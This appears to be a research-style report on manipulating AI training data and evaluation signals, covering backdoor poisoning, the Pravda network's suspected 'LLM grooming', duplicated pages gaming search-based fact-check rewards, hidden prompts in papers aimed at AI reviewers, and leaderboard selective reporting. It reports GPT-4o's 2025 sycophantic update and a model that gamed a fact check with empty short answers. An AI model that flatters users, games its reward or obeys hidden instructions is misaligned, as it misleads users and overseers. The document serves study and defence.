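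A small number of well-designed documents can affect a model. According to research that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Other researchers calculated that for about $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired web addresses to replace 0.01 percent of a large image collection. A backdoor works because its trigger phrase rarely appears elsewhere in the training data. Changing a model's answers about a well-known subject is harder, because the data also contains many other texts about it.

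The best-known suspected attempt at persuasion is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers concluded that the material is aimed at AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

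Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, only about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers attributed them to this lack of coverage and saw little sign of successful grooming.

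The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested claims it already knew to be false, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to obtain misinformation. Its result is relevant to how chatbots handle propaganda, but ordinary users would see such answers less often. Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has found it through search, and one that repeats a claim without a link may have learned it from any of the many sites that carried it. To separate the effects of search from those of training, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search switched off, and preferably compare models trained before and after the network began publishing.

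If gaps in reliable coverage are the problem, the remedy is to publish more reliable material on obscure subjects. Publishers who block crawlers or close down widen these gaps, which gives more opportunity to anyone who wants to fill them.

### What developers can do about it

A developer worried about AI text could run a detector over the crawl and remove the pages it flags. If AI wrote 328 of 1,000 English pages, a detector with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram would remove 238 of the AI pages and 30 of the 672 human pages. The AI share would fall from 33 to 12 percent, with fairly few human pages lost. But among pages that mix English with another language, the detector would discard more than a quarter of those that people wrote. Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that removing all AI text would be a mistake, since some of it helps.

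Detectors of this kind don't check whether a page is true. Developers of coding models could run the code they collect and discard what fails, which would catch some of Poison Fountain's mistakes, but news can't be tested this way.

Older crawls are a safer source of human text, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers hold large collections from before ChatGPT. But a crawl from 2021 contains nothing about a council charge that started later, so developers still need new text.

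Provenance records would help to identify AI output. These are signed records of who made a file and how, attached to the file itself. Dolezal and colleagues favour them over detectors, which may become less reliable, and over watermarks (hidden marks in AI output), which people can easily remove. A signature can show that a particular newspaper published an article, but not that its reporter wrote every sentence without AI. Many honest small sites may never sign anything, so a developer that trusted only signed pages would exclude them.

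Developers can also buy material directly from publishers. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth an estimated $250 million over five years, according to Sadeddine and colleagues. They doubt that developers will ever negotiate with every blog and small newspaper. Licensing will therefore probably preserve what large publishers write but do little for the rare local material that models are most likely to lose.

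Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this developers do. The EU's AI Act requires developers to respect publishers' requests to opt out of training and to publish information about their training data. Researchers can check individual pages in public training sets such as FineWeb, but the leading companies keep their own collections and filters private. The local news site could find out whether its invented 87 percent figure had reached FineWeb, but it could test ChatGPT only by asking it a question and seeing whether the figure appeared in the answer.

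## Effects on the signals used to evaluate and correct models

A developer could keep the local news site's invented 87 percent figure out of its training data and still teach a model to repeat it. Developers score many of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. They also use scores to decide which version to release. If a score comes from checking answers against web search results, and thirty sites carry the figure, an answer that repeats it will look correct.

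Organizations could distort all of the main evaluation signals, but there is much less evidence that they have done so:

| Signal | How an organization could distort it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Have staff or fake accounts reward answers that favour it | Shown in an experiment |
| Clicks and return visits | Hold facts back so that people have to click, or buy fake clicks | Only argued for AI models |
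| Agreement with web sources | Publish one claim on many pages | Parts shown in experiments |
| LLM judges | Write in a style the judge favours, or hide instructions in the text | Style shown in experiments, hidden instructions found in research papers |
| Public tests | Publish pages that mislead rival models | Simulated |
| Leaderboards | Test many versions and publish only the best score | Observed |

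### User ratings and clicks

The best-documented case of user ratings pushing a model toward worse behavior involved no outside organization. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because it made several changes at once, OpenAI could not say how much the ratings contributed.

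OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

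An outside organization could exploit ratings deliberately. A restaurant chain might have its staff ask ChatGPT where to eat and rate up every answer that names the chain. In a 2025 experiment called *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues prompted a model to give either a false answer or a normal one at random, then rated the false one up. After training on those ratings, the model became more likely to give the false answer to other people. Ordinary users' ratings would probably outnumber the staff's on a popular subject, but a few ratings might be all the developer has on a subject few people ask about.

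Clicks are ambiguous even when nobody fakes them. A person may click on a source because the answer was interesting or because it left something out. If the local news site replaced "£50 a year" with "find out what you'll pay", more people might click, and a developer could mistake the page for a more useful source. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that clicks can also fall without any change in satisfaction. Return visits are harder for outsiders to fake, since they would have to run convincing accounts for weeks. Fake clicks are an old problem in online advertising, but AI developers disclose too little about how they use clicks for outsiders to tell whether fake ones have affected a model.

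### Ten pages that look like ten witnesses

Suppose a company claims that its flask keeps coffee hot for 30 hours, when the true figure is 18. Its marketing agency puts the claim on ten websites. Before looking at them, a fact-checking program considers the claim as likely to be true as false, and it assumes that pages of this kind are right 60 percent of the time. If ten writers had each tested a flask separately, the chance that the claim was true would be

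0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) = 98 percent

But if nine of the pages copied the first, they add no information, and the chance is still 60 percent. The text of the ten pages could be the same in both cases. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on what the pages report can be right in both cases, so the program also needs information about each page's sources.

Developers have trained models with checks of this kind. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, split each answer into separate claims, looked for evidence with Google Search, and had an LLM decide which claims the evidence supported. They then rewarded the model by this formula:

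reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a standard answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights.

If an answer makes ten claims and the search supports nine, the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. Adding the false claim of 30 hours, which ten pages support, raises it to 10/12, or 0.83. Adding the true figure of 18 hours, which no page mentions, lowers it to 9/12, or 0.75. The second term also rises for the false claim but not for the true one. Training would therefore push the model towards the agency's figure of 30 hours.

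Chen and colleagues did not test planted pages, but on ordinary questions their training reduced unsupported claims by an average of 23 percentage points across six tests. They needed the second and third terms because their model had learned to pass a simple fact check by writing short answers with little in them to get wrong. When they also rewarded detail, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

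Repetition can mislead a fact checker even when no marketing agency is involved. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE, a search-based checker, read repetitive and misleading search snippets and then accepted a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, when it had four. More searches may not help much, because they can return the same pages. Zhang and colleagues found that one AI research system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

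The closest test of the ten-page example comes from Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not already know the truth, and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none. The table shows how many they accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets:

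| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Models err when they accept a claim more often because they see three copies of a report instead of one. Accepting a single report is not an error in itself, since a person with no other information might also accept a news report about a stranger. The increase from one report to three copies was large for the two smaller models and not statistically significant for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. An agency can have an LLM do this rewording for almost nothing.

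Other experiments point to repeated text as the cause. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts from a government source and a social media account. The models gave the government's version more often until the social media version appeared twice. The repetition shifted answers toward it by about 30 percentage points when both copies came from the same account, and by 34 points when they came from two accounts. Naming both accounts above a single copy shifted answers by only 6 points. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that the same 160 words had 10 to 33 points more influence on small models when presented as four records instead of one.

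Studies disagree on how much repeating a claim sways models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly discounted exact repetitions. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one study in which a word-for-word duplicate did not change answer accuracy and another in which paraphrased repetition changed models' answers more readily than the same number of varied documents. Models' prior knowledge may explain some of the conflict. Metales and colleagues used false claims about facts that models tend to know, and three copies of a claim raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance only from 6 to 16 percent. A planted claim is therefore most likely to succeed when it concerns something obscure, such as a new flask or a council charge.

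### What LLM judges favour

Developers also have LLMs grade answers, because people are slow and expensive. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

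All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. For example, if a model placed its own answer second and the others placed it fourth on average, the difference would be 2. Good writing cannot explain this preference, because every model ranked the same answers. Revealing the models' names reduced the preference only slightly.

A model used as a judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested older open models as judges and never had them judge their own answers. Each judge still gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, and accounting for predictability reduced the effect by 61 percent.

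A company that knows which model will grade its text can exploit this bias by writing the text with that model or a related one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studies the same bias in recruitment, where an applicant may write a CV with the model that later screens it. Longer text may also score better. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

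Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers posted online, by authors at 14 institutions, contained instructions to give a favourable review, in text that was white or too small for a person to notice. One defence of the practice was that it would catch lazy reviewers who let an AI do their work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that year that hiding such text to win a good review was scientific misconduct. For its 2026 conference, ICML itself hid instructions in submitted papers that would make an LLM include particular phrases in its review. It rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had used LLMs to review other people's work after agreeing not to.

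Peer reviews do not directly train models, so this case shows only that people will write for an LLM judge when they have enough to gain. The same method might work on an LLM that grades web pages for a search company.

### Public tests and leaderboards

A public test loses value when its questions and answers end up in training data. Tests that let models search the web have another weakness. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) argues that a developer could publish accurate pages about things that closely resemble the answer to a test question, so that a rival's model gives one of those as its answer instead. Misinformation filters would probably miss these pages, since everything on them is true. The researchers studied this in a simulation by mixing such pages into search results. They did not publish the pages, which could have spoiled later tests for everyone.

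AI developers themselves depend on leaderboards, where a high place brings publicity. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

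*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test many versions and release the best scorer. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of the advantage a developer gains by entering several versions of a model in Arena and publishing only the best score. The same Cohere model, entered twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that picks its highest score benefits from this noise. If 27 identical models had margins of that size, the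 highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

Arena's stronger reply is that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero with more votes. It also argued that when versions really differ, helping a developer find the best one is good. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but the GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt that they do. Singh and colleagues' simulated gain is less reliable than their test with identical models, because it is 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper and 50 points for 20 in another.

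The two sides also disagree about access. Arena said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open models together received 30 percent. Willison was disappointed that Arena did not address selective publication in its first response.

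### Protecting the signals

Private test questions make it harder for developers to prepare their models for a test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that this test used an LLM judge rather than human votes. The result still suggests that developers can train a model to match a test's style without making it better in general.

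Private test questions are difficult to keep secret because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers to get answers. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. For instance, an evaluator that also sells training data to the companies it tests has a conflict of interest that others can examine only if its methods are open.

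A holdout is a set of data, ideally random, that a developer does not use to train or choose a model. Arena now does something similar with votes. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that was tested privately has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. These later votes were not used to choose the version, so they do not carry the same bias as the votes from private testing. Developers may still test several versions without publishing them all.

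A holdout doesn't help if it has the same fault as the signal it checks. Chen and colleagues trained with a fast version of their fact checker and evaluated with the original, partly to show that the model had not just learned to score well with one checker. But both versions used web evidence, so the flask company's ten pages could mislead both. Likewise, a random group of users can't reveal a liking for flattery that most users share.

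Human audits can catch some errors that automatic scores miss, as OpenAI's expert testers nearly did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of how wordy answers were. The LLM ratings correlated much more strongly with text length (0.87) than the human ratings did (0.44). Averaging several LLM judges would not remove a bias they all share, which is one reason Gao and colleagues checked their LLM's quality scores in CHASE against human ratings.

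Human judgments are noisy too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers and excluded one researcher's judgments for poor quality. The other two researchers agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs. An audit therefore needs several careful people to judge each answer, which limits how many answers it can cover.

Developers can also try to keep copied or optimized pages away from the judge. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped articles that seemed to copy one another, and showed the judge only one from each group. When phi4 was the judge, it accepted 9 percent of copied lies, down from roughly 60 percent, and its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. When Llama 3.2 was the judge, its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

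A rule that accepts any claim with two separate sources depends on recognizing copies. A standard program that compares wording caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an LLM had rewritten. The rule would often fail even against reprints, since the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. Comparing the names, dates and numbers in two articles caught 91 percent of rewrites by the LLM phi4, but only 17 percent of articles in which journalists had reworked the same source and added details of their own. No method tested could identify two websites whose operators had agreed on a lie and written it up separately.

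Telling a model to count each source only once can make its probability estimates less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each report right 65 percent of the time, and told them how closely the reports depended on one another. When reports from the same source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they ignored useful evidence, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when the reports were pure copies.

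Another option is to check answers against a fixed collection of trusted documents instead of the open web, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does. An LLM looks for contradictions between the answer and the documents, and the model gets a reward of 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. The agency's ten pages wouldn't affect the reward as long as nobody added them to the collection. But the false claim about the flask would still pass if no trusted document contradicted it, and so would a wrong price for garden waste until someone added the council's decision.
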